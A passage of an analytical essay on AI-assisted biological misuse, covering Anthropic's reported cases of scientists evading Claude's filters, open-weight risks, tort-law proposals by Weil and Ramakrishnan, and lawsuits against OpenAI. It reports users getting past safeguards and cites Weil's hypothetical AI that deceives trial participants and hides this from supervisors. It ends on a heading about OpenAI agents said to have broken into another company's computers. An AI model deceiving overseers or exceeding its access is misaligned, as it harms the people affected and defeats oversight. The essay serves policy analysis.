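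The users appeared to be working scientists, and in four of the five cases Anthropic saw links to a state institution or research programme. Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases, but its filters had stopped much less of the work.

| Who the user appeared to be | Subject | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists planning work at a military research institute | A mosquito-borne virus | Blocked help with a grant application, but not later editing |
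| A researcher with a credible institution | Bird flu | Kept the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| An applicant from a state-linked disease laboratory | The virus family that includes smallpox | Let the work through |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme | Animal venoms, for new medicines | Let most of the work through |
| A researcher in a national programme | Toxins, mostly for medical use | Let most of the work through |

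The amount of help varied. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic estimates that it mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study planning. In the third case, a customer used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and experimental design.

Banning the accounts did not always end the activity. In the first case, Anthropic worked with partners to shut down the networks that had provided access, and shared its findings with governments and the other affected AI companies. The operator of the service returned within days. The research also continued, and Claude later helped edit its results.

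Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for breaking its rules on which countries people may use Claude from, so it did not have to decide what the research was for. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country might have kept their account.

### Why nobody could settle what they intended

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* makes the same point. The headline also mentions cases linked to Iran, but those were separate from the biology cases and concerned influence campaigns, surveillance and naval targets.

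Biological research is often dual-use, meaning that the same work can serve good or harmful ends. Knowing how a virus causes disease can help one person develop a vaccine and another make the virus more harmful, and both may ask a chatbot the same questions.

The people in these cases hid what they were doing to get around Anthropic's restrictions, but this is less of a warning sign than it would normally be, because the company does not offer Claude in the countries concerned. A scientist there who wanted help with a cancer drug would have had to do the same. The fifth case looks somewhat more suspicious because the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxins vague in progress reports, though that might also be ordinary secrecy about unpublished or government work.

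Anthropic argues that an innocent appearance is weak evidence that research is harmless. Skilled attackers know that AI companies are watching and can keep each request plausible. Researchers may also not know what their own work is for. Most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

This warning is fair, but a project's innocent appearance is not evidence of guilt. Without better information, the most useful guide is how common harmless projects are among similar users. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

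The five cases are good evidence that trained researchers with access to laboratories want to use these models and can get around restrictions on them. None of the cases involves a novice who was close to having a weapon, and Anthropic says they are not evidence of an imminent threat aided by Claude. They also don't show that novices aren't trying, because a search of activity linked to state institutions would be unlikely to find a lone amateur.

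These users fit neither threshold well. They have more training than the people the lower threshold covers, and a model could help them without being able to replace a world-leading expert. Anthropic built the filters to keep novices from obtaining known weapons, so the filters let most of the toxin research through, as intended. The company now concludes that filters alone cannot separate helpful from harmful uses in such technical areas. It wants to offer its strongest biological capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked.

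Such checks should make it harder to use false identities, but an insider like Bruce Ivins, the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters, would probably have passed them.

### The limits of a company's own account

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries because identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. It also chose which cases to publish, and the public version of its August *Risk Report* (2026) leaves out some material.

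Anthropic writes the thresholds, designs the tests and decides whether to release the model, which it then sells. In February, it concluded that its continued development of AI was good for society on balance, because the work kept the company in a position to do things that might be beneficial. That may be true, but any AI company would like to reach the same conclusion about itself.

Anthropic's Risk Reports estimate the danger its models add to what already exists and, separately, the danger if every developer had similar models and practices. Anthropic includes the second estimate because a developer can always say that its model adds little danger, since attackers could use a rival's model instead, and if every developer says so, none of them has to act.

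Independent checks are still limited. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* points out that Anthropic's judgement of that model depended heavily on tests that take a lot of human work and would be expensive for other researchers to repeat. The newest automated test for the higher threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

In November 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported on its tests of the safeguards on Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) describes the result. The result is a reason not to take any company's description of its safeguards on trust, but it is not specific evidence about biological weapons.

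Self-reporting still has some value. Anthropic disclosed that a banned operator had returned within days and that its filters had let three of the five projects through. Companies have little reason to invent facts that embarrass them, so these admissions are more believable than Anthropic's assurances that the risk is low. Publishing them may also expose Anthropic to liability if a court treats them as proof that it could foresee harm. A rival that publishes nothing may have just as many such users.

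### Models that no developer monitors

Anthropic could find these projects because it runs Claude on its own computers. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see how others use it on theirs. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that nobody can recall such a model after its release, either.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* argues that open-weight models could soon cross critical thresholds. These models give attackers more ways to interfere with safeguards, and researchers know less about how to defend them. Some training methods make it harder to teach an open-weight model harmful behaviour with a small number of examples, but a determined user can use many more. Openness also benefits safety because independent researchers can study the model without the developer's permission, which they cannot do with Claude.

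The protections on closed models may therefore only delay the risk. If the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by a year, a model as capable as Claude Opus 4 would have been free to download by May 2026, without the filters that Anthropic had thought necessary.

Copying could shorten the delay. Anthropic accuses seven Chinese laboratories of secretly collecting Claude's answers on a large scale to train their own models. Its research suggests that a copied model can gain dangerous biological abilities even if the collected answers contain little biology, while Claude's safeguards do not carry over. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. The technical claim is still plausible, because a model that reasons better in general will probably reason better about biology.

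In October 2026, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues), in which open-weight models are also central. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to an AI-enabled terrorist attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work backwards to the causes. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack may happen.

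Casper explained some of the reasoning in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*. The paper counts a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Casper expects the attack to be biological, chemical or digital, because companies and governments mainly test for these dangers. He also expects that the attacker will probably have used either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards.

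These predictions describe how an attack would happen but do not establish how likely one is. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, predicts that AI's effect on terrorism will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. The two views are compatible because AI could change most terrorism only gradually and still make a rare disaster possible.

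Casper's prediction about the model rules out little except an attack using a closed model with good safeguards, and almost any safeguards would look poor after a disaster. To test the prediction fairly, people would have to agree beforehand on what counts as poor safeguards. It would also be hard to confirm that an open-weight model had played a role. If the attacker had run the model on a private computer and destroyed the machine, investigators might never learn that AI had been involved.

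## Gabriel Weil's proposal and the economics of suing developers

If investigators trace an attack to a particular model, the victims can try to sue its developer. But the prospect of a lawsuit helps prevent attacks only if it leads developers to take more care beforehand. It is a weaker deterrent when the harm would exceed what the developer could pay, and a biological disaster could easily be that large. Weil accepts this but thinks courts could get around the problem by making developers pay heavily for smaller harms that could have been far worse.

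### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends on whether the government or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for the full harm, whether it might escape being sued, and how much each system costs to run. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, thought the law had broadly made sensible choices by these tests, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment.

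A developer knows more than any regulator about what its model can do and what a safeguard would cost, so there is a case for relying on lawsuits, which let the developer choose its precautions and pay damages if they fail. The developer's advantage in knowledge is probably smaller for biological weapons than for most AI risks, because the danger also depends on who wants to attack and how skilled they are. A government's intelligence agencies are likely to know more about that than an AI company does.

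*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008), an entry in a dictionary of economics, explains that lawsuits have an advantage when victims can naturally see how they were harmed. But people infected in an attack might know only that they were ill, much as Aum's neighbours in 1993 knew only that there was a bad smell.

The risk that a developer might be unable to pay for the harm it causes is a strong reason for regulation. A company that could not pay the full damages (a "judgment-proof" company) takes too few precautions and does too much of the risky activity, because others bear part of the loss. Ramakrishnan thinks that some kinds of misuse could bankrupt even the richest AI developers. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider an enormous bill unfair or bad for society.

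A developer might also never be sued. The families would have to learn that the attacker used AI, identify the model and prove that it made a difference. Ramakrishnan is fairly hopeful about the last step, because American judges often relax the rules on causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In one case, a ship's captain chose not to search for a sailor who had fallen overboard and had not been seen for more than five hours. The shipowner had to pay full damages, although nobody could prove that a search would have saved the sailor. A judge might be similarly lenient with a family suing a reckless developer whose model may or may not have doubled an attacker's chances. This leniency is less useful to families who cannot tell which model the attacker used, which is a particular problem with open-weight models.

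Running costs slightly favour lawsuits, because nobody pays for them until harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to check companies every year. But once lawsuits begin, Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least as much as victims receive. Running costs should carry little weight here, since only a handful of companies build the most advanced models and either system would cost very little compared with a pandemic.

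Two of the tests therefore favour lawsuits and two favour regulation, but the two that favour regulation matter more as the possible disaster grows. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell found that neither tool alone leads to the right amount of precaution, because regulators know too little and the people causing the risk may escape suit or be unable to pay. Using both is generally better than relying on either.

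### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how large the problem can be. A biological disaster would cause $1 trillion in harm, the developer has $100 billion in assets, and a suit against it would succeed half the time. The developer could cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.5% by spending $2 billion a year on safeguards.

Society should want the developer to buy these safeguards. They cost $2 billion a year and reduce the expected harm by 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion a year. The developer benefits much less. If a disaster happened, it would have an even chance of losing nothing and could not lose more than its $100 billion, so it would lose $50 billion on average. The safeguards save it 0.5% of that, or $0.25 billion a year. A developer that considered only its own finances would skip them, leaving society $3 billion a year worse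 off.

The table separates the two causes by showing how much the safeguards would save the developer each year.

| | Developer can pay $1 trillion | Developer can pay $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Suit always succeeds | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Suit succeeds half the time | $2.5 billion | $0.25 billion |

The developer's limited assets weaken its incentive to buy safeguards more than its chance of winning in court does. A developer that could pay damages in full would buy the safeguards even if it expected to win half of the suits, because its expected liability of $2.5 billion would exceed their $2 billion cost. With the same 50% chance of escaping liability, this developer would need assets of at least $800 billion before the threat of a suit justified that cost.

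Shavell describes how courts can make up for defendants who escape liability by raising the damages for those who don't. If half escape, courts should double the award. But doubling a $1 trillion judgment would not further deter a company with $100 billion, which could not pay either amount.

The remedy could work for a smaller attack. If an attack killed 100 people and did $1 billion of harm, the same developer could pay twice that amount and stay in business. Even if half of such suits failed, doubling the damages in the others would give it the full incentive to prevent the attack. Lawsuits are therefore a much more plausible defence against an attack just above the thresholds of 50 or 100 casualties in the AI laws and bills than against one that starts a pandemic.

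The calculation leaves out other reasons a company might be careful, including its reputation and its staff's wish not to help a mass murderer. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that companies fear the bad publicity from a lawsuit more than the money they might have to pay. Publicity can strengthen the deterrent for ordinary harms, but it adds less when the company expects to go bankrupt anyway. Its executives would still care about their own reputations.

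Shavell lists several ways, apart from safety regulation, to deal with defendants who can't pay. The law can require a minimum level of assets, impose criminal penalties, or make whoever controls the defendant pay too. Under the last option, a technology giant might have to pay for harm caused by a smaller AI company it controls. A minimum-asset rule would keep poorly funded developers out of the market, but requiring each company to hold $1 trillion would be unrealistic. Pooling payment among developers could raise the total available without requiring any single company to hold that much.

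### Punitive damages after a near miss

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes charging developers for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. After a near miss, meaning a small harm that shows a much larger one was possible, the court would add punitive damages based on the catastrophe that could have happened. The developer would still be solvent and could pay.

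Weil illustrates his proposal with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system has trouble recruiting people honestly, so it deceives and pressures them into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. One hundred people each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Since 0.2% of $1 trillion is $2 billion, punitive damages would total $2 billion. Divided among the 100 people, that is $20 million each, on top of their compensation.

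In this illustration, a $2 billion award covers the full risk only if using such a system always leads to a near miss and a successful suit. If that happened one time in ten, developers would pay an average of $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up for the nine times they paid nothing.

The same reasoning applies to the invented developer with $100 billion. Suppose that its $2 billion safeguards also cut the yearly chance of a near miss from 10% to 5%, and that the victims of a near miss always win. Each award would have to reach $40 billion for the safeguards to pay for themselves, because 5% of $40 billion is $2 billion. To match the $5 billion benefit to society, each award would have to reach $100 billion. (These figures ignore the $0.25 billion that the developer already saves through the lower risk of a disaster.)

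An award of $100 billion would take everything the developer has. If victims won only half of the near-miss suits, the awards would have to double to $80 billion and $200 billion, and the developer couldn't pay the larger award. Weil's remedy can therefore run into the same limit it is meant to avoid. It works best when near misses are much more common than disasters, and it would do nothing if there were never any near misses. If the safeguards cut the yearly chance of a near miss from 50% to 25%, an award of $20 billion would be enough to match the benefit to society.

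The proposal also faces legal obstacles. American courts normally require malice or recklessness to award punitive damages, and Weil thinks victims are unlikely to prove either in most cases of harm from AI. Judges are also reluctant to approve punitive damages that are many times the compensation, and in the clinical trial example they are 200 times as large. Weil argues that state courts can change these rules, but he would prefer legislatures to do it, because companies respond to what they expect to pay and court decisions come slowly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also suggests putting part of the punitive damages into a fund for AI safety.

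To set the award, someone would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that never happened. GovAI's 90% range for the yearly chance that a lone attacker or very small group with capable AI would start an epidemic ran from 0.15% to 13%. An award based on the top of that range would be almost 90 times as large as one based on the bottom.

Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of how large the risk is, and that a jury would at least have seen how the system failed. That is fair, but a regulator can often manage with a rougher estimate. In the invented example, the safeguards are worth their cost if they cut the yearly risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. A regulator who required them would be right whether the true reduction was 0.3 or 3 points, but the correct punitive award would be ten times as large in the second case.

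### Whether biological misuse gives any warning

In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) acknowledges that his remedy fails for catastrophes that smaller warnings are unlikely to precede, but he sees no strong reason to think AI catastrophes usually follow this pattern. However, his main example is a system that misbehaves by itself, which might well show its faults in minor ways first. With biological misuse, a warning would require an attacker to partly succeed.

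Past cases suggest that many near misses in biology would never lead to a lawsuit. Aum made ten failed attempts with biological weapons, but they caused no known casualties, and the authorities did not learn of them for years. Even if a chatbot had helped, nobody could have sued over an injury. The five research projects that Anthropic reported in September 2026 may have been useful warnings, but they also left no injured person to bring a claim.

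The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people, are closer to the kind of case Weil has in mind. If an AI model had helped the sender, the families could have argued that its developer had risked something much worse, but they would have needed evidence of how much worse. Anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, so a small anthrax attack is an uncertain guide to whether the same model could help somebody start an epidemic. A lawsuit could also take years, as Maureen Stevens's did, lasting almost eight.

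A contagious virus might give the least warning, because a failed attack may leave no trace and a successful one can grow from a few cases into a disaster before anyone sues. Attacks with toxins or anthrax seem more likely to cause the limited harm that Weil's proposal depends on. Hardly anyone has tried either kind of attack, so this is an inference from very few examples.

Harms outside biology can also be near misses. If weak safeguards let someone use a model to plan a poisoning or a cyberattack, they might also let someone else use it to plan a biological attack. But under Weil's proposal, punitive damages would be available only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger risk. A developer that had ignored every warning from its safety staff might meet that test, but one whose chatbot had only failed to detect signs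 of a user's anger probably would not.

Weil also recognises that developers might learn to prevent near misses without doing much to prevent catastrophes. Suppose the invented developer could buy a cheap filter for $0.5 billion a year that halved the chance of a near miss, from 10% to 5%, but left the chance of a disaster at 1%. With awards of $40 billion per near miss, the filter would save it $2 billion a year. If the better safeguards then halved near misses again, to 2.5%, they would save only another $1 billion in awards, so the developer would not spend $2 billion on them. The chance of a disaster would remain 1%, with fewer near misses to warn of it.

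Weil therefore wants the size of the award to depend heavily on how closely the small harm and the catastrophe are linked. In biology, a court would have little evidence for judging that link.

The law can let a regulator punish a company for a dangerous lapse even if nobody was hurt, but a fine has to be large enough to deter companies. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which makes large companies report their risks and safeguards, limits financial penalties to $1 million. A penalty that small would hardly persuade a company to spend $2 billion.

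### The dispute over strict liability

Weil wants developers to be strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even when they took reasonable care. Under negligence, a developer can avoid liability by following established safety practices, but Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe. Strict liability would give companies a reason to look for better methods. Shavell's analysis supports part of this argument, because it shows that negligence does little to control conduct that courts find hard to judge, such as how much research a company does or how much risky activity it undertakes.

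Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would cover far too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a digital wallet and steal the money. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay because the model's lessons made the theft possible. Few people would want that result, and he doubts courts would accept it.

A narrower rule could cover only abnormally dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. This would exclude the case of the programming teacher, but courts would have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to count. Courts are also less likely to call an activity abnormal once it becomes common, and Ramakrishnan expects highly dangerous abilities to spread to more developers. A legislature could write a definition that still applies when the abilities are common, but it would also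 have to decide which abilities are dangerous enough.

The deeper disagreement is about how liability would affect useful research. A model that answers questions about viruses may help thousands of scientists and one attacker. The developer receives only a small part of the value of a new vaccine, but under strict liability it could have to pay for all the harm from an attack, so it would have a reason to block many questions that society would want it to answer. Weil replies that governments should reward the benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not change how the developer treats a particular question, because the company would still avoid a possible lawsuit by refusing to answer, however large its grant. The subsidy would have to reward individual kinds of answer, which would be very hard to administer.

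This objection is strong for questions that many scientists ask but weaker for the few abilities that mainly help attackers. It also matters less if a developer can check who its users are and give vaccine researchers more access than the public gets.

Ramakrishnan's other main objection concerns insolvency. Suppose a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in one of two ways, each with a 1% chance of disaster. A disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage if the developer chose the more profitable way and $1 trillion if it chose the other. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable way. Under negligence, choosing the safer way might persuade a jury that the developer was careful, and then it would owe nothing. Its lawyers would have a strong argument for good safety practices, because following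 them could save the business.

He gives a more detailed example in which a disaster would cost $200 billion and the developer has $5 billion. The first three columns below follow his figures. The remaining columns add each safety programme's cost to the expected losses and assume that victims win whenever the law entitles them to. The last column also assumes that the court regards the advanced programme as reasonable care.

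| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total cost to society | Cost to developer under strict liability | Cost to developer under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million | $200 million |

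The developer's cheapest choice under strict liability is the basic programme. Under negligence, it chooses the advanced one, because spending $50 million frees it from any liability. Ramakrishnan is therefore right that negligence can work better than strict liability when a disaster would bankrupt the company.

But neither rule leads the developer to choose the comprehensive programme, which is by far the best for society. If the court demanded that programme, the developer would save money by choosing the basic one, which would cost it $60 million including expected losses, and accepting that it would be negligent, so a stricter standard could make the world less safe. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both stronger programmes, but on these figures the incentive is too small to make it choose the comprehensive one.

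The $2 billion safeguards in the earlier example have the same problem. Even if buying them freed the developer from all liability, they would save it $0.5 billion a year instead of $0.25 billion, which is still only a quarter of their cost.

Weil also argues for strict liability because negligence law cannot deal with a model that is dangerous despite every known precaution. According to Ramakrishnan, Weil believes a court could not identify a precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan disagrees, because releasing the model could itself be negligent. Pennsylvania's highest court has said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could reason the same way about a model that greatly helped people make biological weapons and that nobody knew how to safeguard.

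### Lawsuits or regulation as the main defence

The case for relying mainly on lawsuits begins with a mismatch between who benefits from AI and who bears the risk. The standard economic answer is to make whoever creates a risk pay for it. Governments can do this for carbon dioxide with a tax, since the damage from an extra ton is relatively easy to estimate. It is much harder to estimate how much one decision at an AI company adds to the chance of a disaster. Weil therefore prefers to assign liability after harm occurs, when a court can examine what happened and who was responsible.

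The best argument for lawsuits in a field where new models appear every few months is that they don't depend on a regulator foreseeing the danger. A rule written for one generation of models may require useless precautions for the next and fail to cover a serious fault. A jury can consider the precautions that were available for the model an attacker used. Weil also argues that regulators can force companies to adopt known safety practices but are poorly placed to make them discover new ones.

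Van der Merwe and colleagues accept much of this. They add that companies may find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency. But they would choose regulation over lawsuits if they could have only one, mainly because lawsuits cannot deter harms that exceed a company's resources. They see lawsuits as a stopgap until regulation arrives and a useful supplement afterwards.

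They also worry that how well the threat of lawsuits deters a company depends on how dangerous the company thinks its model is. The developer that most underestimates the risk will be the most willing to release its model. If the hypothetical developer thought a disaster was a tenth as likely as it really is, it would expect the safeguards to save it only $25 million a year. A rule that requires the safeguards applies to overconfident companies too.

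Weil would deal with overconfidence through compulsory insurance. Developers would need more coverage as their models became more dangerous. They could not release a model unless they found an insurer or had enough money to cover the risk themselves. Weil admits that this is partly a form of regulation.

In theory, insurance could also solve the problem of a developer being unable to pay the full damages. If an insurer covered the full $1 trillion and could check the hypothetical developer's safeguards, those safeguards would reduce the insurer's expected payments by $2.5 billion a year, even if half of the suits failed. If the developer's premium fell by the same amount, spending the $2 billion on safeguards would be worthwhile.

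Such an insurer would be hard to find. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually cap their payouts and may be unable to price a risk that is both unprecedented and very uncertain. Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, argues that whether a business should pay for all the harm it causes depends on the kind of risk that remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He thinks AI financial advisers fail this test because a market crash hurts many customers at once. A pandemic would create a similar problem for an AI developer's insurer.

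Lawsuits can also force companies to disclose what they knew. Victims who must prove negligence have a reason to look for internal warnings, rushed tests and precautions that managers rejected. Ramakrishnan cites evidence that private lawsuits have helped start recalls of dangerous cars. After a biological attack, regulators and other companies could learn what went wrong from the evidence uncovered in a lawsuit, even if the defendant could pay only a small part of the damages. But a settlement can prevent this. In the anthrax case, the family's lawyers had to return or destroy the sensitive documents they had obtained.

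The threat of disclosure may also make companies learn less about their own models. A developer that tests whether its model can help with biological weapons might create a document that a victim's lawyer later uses to show the developer knew of the danger. Punitive damages make that document more costly. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society depends heavily on AI companies to discover the risks of their own products. This may be the most serious drawback for biological misuse, since much of the evidence about what current models can do comes from the developers' own tests.

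He suggests several changes that legislatures could make. A developer could owe extra damages if it failed to look for and disclose harm, or if it ignored a precaution that a comparable company used and that might have prevented the disaster. Directors and senior managers could be personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not hired independent experts to look for the danger. None of them could pay for a pandemic either, but they might worry more about losing their own savings than about the company going bankrupt. Even so, he doubts these changes would be enough, and wants the law to require testing and to give independent people the power to check it before anyone is hurt.

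A large lawsuit could even increase the danger while it is under way. A company that expects to lose everything in court has little more to lose, so Ramakrishnan warns that it might take greater risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. An AI developer facing ruin after one disaster could rush out a more powerful model. A regulator with the authority to stop the release could prevent that, but a court hearing a claim for damages would normally decide only what the company owed for the first disaster.

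Weil lists other limits of lawsuits that matter for biological attacks. American victims could sue a foreign developer, but might struggle to collect damages if it had few assets in the United States. A treaty to enforce each other's judgments would help, although Weil doubts that the United States and China would agree to one. Lawsuits also have little influence on governments, which are often immune and whose officials care more about politics than about damages. Even a developer that expected to pay for harm done with a stolen model might be unable to keep out another country's hackers. Weil therefore accepts that some regulation and direct government help with security may be necessary.

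## Lawsuits against OpenAI over violence and escaped agents

Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree mostly about how courts might treat AI developers. Dozens of pending lawsuits are beginning to test this, although none of the main ones involves a biological weapon. According to Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents many of the victims, courts were still working through preliminary questions in May 2026. The most useful comparisons with a biological attack are the claims over a mass shooting in Canada, whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT, and California's suit over OpenAI's experimental agents. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and these broke into another company's computers.

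### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at the local school, and then herself. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, Bond (2026) reports that the victims allege OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning". OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. She opened another, which the company says it did not know about until after the shooting.

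The two sides disagree about how OpenAI made that decision. The victims allege that its investigators considered her a credible threat to real people and wanted to alert the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that senior managers overruled them. Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports a claim that 12 staff reviewed her conversations. Some of the victims also blame executives responsible for public relations. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that public relations played any part.

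The conversations would show how clear the warning was, but OpenAI has refused to give them to the provincial government, according to Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*.

On 29 April 2026 the families of seven victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco. They claimed negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, product liability and unfair business practices. Thirty people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, filed similar suits on 2 September. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). On 21 September the province announced its own suit in the same court, accusing OpenAI of negligence for failing to alert the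 police. The province would spend any money it won on the community, including a new school.

### Whether OpenAI had to call the police

Like Maureen Stevens in the anthrax case, the victims must overcome the general rule that nobody has a duty to control a stranger's conduct. The closest precedent is probably *Tarasoff*, a 1976 decision by California's Supreme Court. It held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. OpenAI's investigators, like a therapist, had allegedly read a person's private thoughts and judged her dangerous. But OpenAI was not treating her, and a court may hesitate to impose a therapist's duties on a company with hundreds of millions of users.

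The victims could also rely on OpenAI's own promises. The company has said that it notifies the police when conversations show "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", although it could argue that a threat eight months before an attack was not imminent. The families also blame the product, calling the attack an "entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices", Michigan Public (2026) reports. A claim about the product avoids the question of whether OpenAI had to report a user, but the families would have to show that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack.

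Lee's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* says the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. Causation may be the largest obstacle. The province argues that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", but a civil court must find that the call probably would have prevented it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a call had a 75% chance of leading to a police visit, that a visit had a 75% chance of ending the attacker's access to guns, and that losing access had a 75% chance of preventing an attack eight months later. Although each step is likely, the chance of all three is only 42%.

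Alerting the police does not always prevent violence. In *Tarasoff* itself, the therapist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the patient and then released him. He killed the woman about two months later.

OpenAI's first defence is that the case belongs in Canada. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuit* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the shooting involves British Columbia's policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. According to the summary of one motion in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), much of the evidence on causation is also in Canada, beyond the reach of a California court's subpoenas. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replies that the decision not to call the police was made in the United States.

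A dismissal on this ground would not settle whether OpenAI was at fault, and the victims could sue in British Columbia instead. They might receive less there, because Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering. When the province sued in September, no court had tested any of the allegations.

### Foreseeability and free speech in the other suits

Bond counted more than 30 other suits filed against AI companies by September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025, claiming negligence and defective design. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his delusions. In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had led his son to attempt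 a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport before killing himself. All three cases were pending in May, according to Edelson PC, which represents the families.

In one of the few rulings so far, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit against OpenAI over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge did not expect a parallel state case to resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling therefore gives little indication of whether an AI company is liable for a user's violence.

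OpenAI has a better argument about foreseeability where it had no specific warning. A woman is suing it over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answers that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It can hardly say the same about Van Rootselaar, whose account it had already closed because of what she wrote. The company could still argue that her crime, and not its silence, was the legal cause of the deaths, but that argument is weaker when the defendant had reason to fear such a crime.

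An AI company can also claim that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects what its chatbot writes. Section 230 prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else provided. It applies poorly to a chatbot because the model generates the answers itself.

Whether free speech law protects a chatbot's output is a more open question. In October 2024 a mother sued Character.AI and Google over her son's suicide, claiming wrongful death, negligence and a defective product. A federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the suit in May 2025 and was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology* notes, so no appeals court will decide the question in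 that case.

Instructions for committing a crime get less protection than most speech. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers that the murderer had followed. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, which no AI developer would concede. These defences are weak against the claim that OpenAI should have called the police, because that claim concerns the company's silence and not ChatGPT's answers.

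### California's suit over escaped agents

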